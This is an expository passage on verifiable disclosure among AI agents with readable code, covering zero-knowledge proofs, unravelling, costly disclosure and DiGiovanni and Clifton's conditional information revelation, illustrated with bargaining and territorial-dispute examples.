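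If all these conditions held, AIXItl could win. Omega would accept any machine that was certain to drop its cargo, so AIXItl could learn to do this as it learns any other useful action. Somebody with access to Rob's memory would have to produce the proof, which would take even more computation than AIXItl's own search. The $99 comes from letting Omega check behaviour instead of the arrangement of registers. A zero-knowledge proof also prevents Omega from learning anything else that it could use against Rob.

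The earlier bargaining example shows that benefit more clearly. The counterpart offers 4 of the 10 units if it hasn't read the agent's code and 1 if it has. Suppose it also refuses to negotiate without evidence that the agent will honour the deal.

| What the counterpart learns | What it does | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses to negotiate | 0 |
| The whole program | Offers 1 | 1 |
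| Only that the agent honours deals | Offers 4 | 4 |

The agent loses the whole deal if it keeps its dispositions secret, and 3 units of the price if it reveals them. It can avoid both losses by proving only that it is honest, as long as the counterpart infers nothing from what it leaves unproved.

### When silence gives the agent away

That condition is hard to meet when proofs cost little. Suppose three agents complete 90, 60 and 30 per cent of their jobs. A finished job is worth $100 to customers, who compete for agents and so pay each one what they expect its work to be worth. Each agent can prove its record at no cost or say nothing, but can't fake a proof.

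If all three stay silent, customers can't tell them apart and pay each $60. The best agent can get $90 by proving its record, so it does. Customers now know that a silent agent is one of the other two, and pay it $45. The middle agent can get $60 by proving its record, so it does too. Only the worst agent is still silent, so customers pay it $30. Although it has revealed nothing, it gets what it would have got if customers had read its code, whereas it would have got $60 if no agent had been able to prove anything.

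Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. Each salesman can get at least what full disclosure would bring him. The buyer's beliefs are correct on average, so no salesman can get more without another getting less. In the example, the agents can secure $90, $60 and $30, which add up to the $180 that customers will pay. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to a working paper by Sanford Grossman, who published his version in 1981.

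The agent that accepts an offer of 1 unit faces the same problem. Suppose half of all agents refuse anything below 4 units and can easily prove it. They will prove it, and the counterpart will offer 1 unit to any agent that doesn't. Zero-knowledge proofs can therefore undermine the secrecy they are meant to protect, because every agent with a good record on some point can use them to prove that point without revealing anything else.

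### What stops the unravelling

Lecture slides titled *Disclosure models* (2025) give two assumptions behind the result: disclosure costs nothing, and the audience knows that the other side has the information. The first fails if, for example, each proof costs $20. The best agent still gains by proving its record, since it keeps $70 and would get at most $60 by staying silent. The middle agent stays silent because it would keep only $40 after paying for a proof, less than the $45 that customers pay silent agents. The worst agent also gets $45, which is $15 more than it would get if proofs were free.

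Unravelling also weakens if some agents can't prove their records. Suppose half the agents of each kind can't. Customers can then no longer assume that a silent agent has something to hide, and they pay $52.50 for one. The worst agents gain, but an excellent agent that can't prove its record gets $37.50 less than it is worth, and $7.50 less than if no agent could prove anything. If only 1 per cent of agents lacked proof, a silent agent would get about $31. An honest agent whose fixed code is too complicated to verify therefore does worse as other agents become easier to verify, even though nobody has learned anything about it.

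Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. He also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one. So a counterpart with little time may learn only an agent's best points.

An agent may also not know what its audience wants, and Bond and Zeng (2018) study silence as a response. A proof that an agent always gives way could attract a partner who dislikes conflict or a threatener looking for an easy victim. A good enough reputation may also make proof unnecessary. Bond and Zeng report research by Bederson and colleagues in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while the next best did so to stand out from those below.

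Unravelling may never start if the counterpart would use the information to take the agent's whole gain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses disclosure in such cases. Suppose three buying agents have fixed code that accepts any price up to $90, $60 and $35 respectively, and the seller's goods cost her nothing. If all three are silent, she does best to ask each for $60, which two of them accept. The first agent keeps $30 and the others keep nothing. If an agent proved its exact limit, she would charge that amount, so none of them gains by proving it.

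A vaguer proof can still start the process. Suppose the agents with limits of $60 and $35 each prove only that their limit is no higher than $60. The seller then asks them for $35, because asking for $60 would bring in only $30 on average. The middle agent keeps $25. But the seller now knows that a silent agent will pay $90, and charges it that much. The agents' average gain falls from $10 to about $8.30. This fits the finding in *From Design to Disclosure* that, in some equilibria, the informed side is worse off than if it could disclose nothing. It is also an equilibrium for every agent to stay silent if the seller assumes that anyone who offers the vaguer proof has a limit of $60.

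### Disclosing only to those who have committed

Sometimes revealing the helpful fact also reveals the dangerous one. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two countries in a territorial dispute. The following version adds numbers.

The territory is worth 100, and a war costs each side 10. Country 2 wins with probability 60 per cent if its army is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak. Country 1 doesn't know which when it offers a split. If it thinks the chance of a strong army is below 60 per cent, its best offer is 20, which only a weak country 2 would accept. A strong country 2 goes to war and expects 60 − 10 = 50, while country 1 expects 40 − 10 = 30.

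Country 2 could let inspectors in to see its army, and country 1 would then offer 50. But the inspectors would also find a weak point, and country 2 would lose 15 if country 1 attacked it. That would leave country 2 with 35, so it keeps the inspectors out and the war goes ahead. Unravelling doesn't occur here because even the strong country prefers not to reveal its army.

Country 2 can solve this by admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has already bound itself to offer a strong country 60 and to leave the weak point alone. If country 2 is strong, it gets 60 and country 1 gets 40, so each gets 10 more than it would from war. A weak country can't claim the larger share, because the inspectors would see that its army is weak.

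In the general model, each player has private information and submits a device that responds to the other players' devices. The device determines how the player acts and who receives the player's information. If every player submits the expected device, they all disclose their information and carry out an agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others share information only among themselves and punish that player.

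DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure against this punishment. Every equilibrium also meets that condition. The players can therefore reach efficient outcomes even where ordinary disclosure fails. The theorem shows only that these equilibria exist, so the players still have to settle on one and may disagree about which is fair.

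The assumptions are demanding. Disclosure must be verifiable, the devices must be binding and visible to one another, and the players need a shared source of randomness, though not a mediator. The simplest devices are also as brittle as CliqueBot, because they recognise only the exact devices they expect. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt εGroundedFairBot to this setting in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), a later version of the paper. Their program discloses and cooperates if it finds that the others would do the same, and otherwise usually punishes them. A shared random signal occasionally makes all copies cooperate without checking, which ends the chain of simulations but makes the program slightly exploitable. If the highest possible payoff is 100 and ε is 0.01, a player could gain at most about 2 by submitting a different program.

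An agent doesn't need conditional disclosure if it can reveal its strength without revealing its weak point, as DiGiovanni and Clifton note of country 2. A zero-knowledge proof might make this possible for a program. It is harder for a neural network whose strategy and secrets are spread over the same weights, and DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that sharing such weights could expose exploitable information.

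The devices raise the same difficulty, since a counterpart that reads an agent's code to check its commitment may find the agent's private information there. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also doubts that agents can practically reveal their strategies or source code, and adds that their commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the part of the code that holds the secrets separate. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read one another's full code and report only what their devices allow. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents.

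As in the Precommitment game, the agents would still have to show that the code in the box governs what they do outside it. An agent with fixed code can take part only if its designer gave it a suitable device and other agents can understand it. DiGiovanni and Clifton think it is unclear whether independently trained neural networks could understand one another's commitments unless their developers had coordinated in advance.
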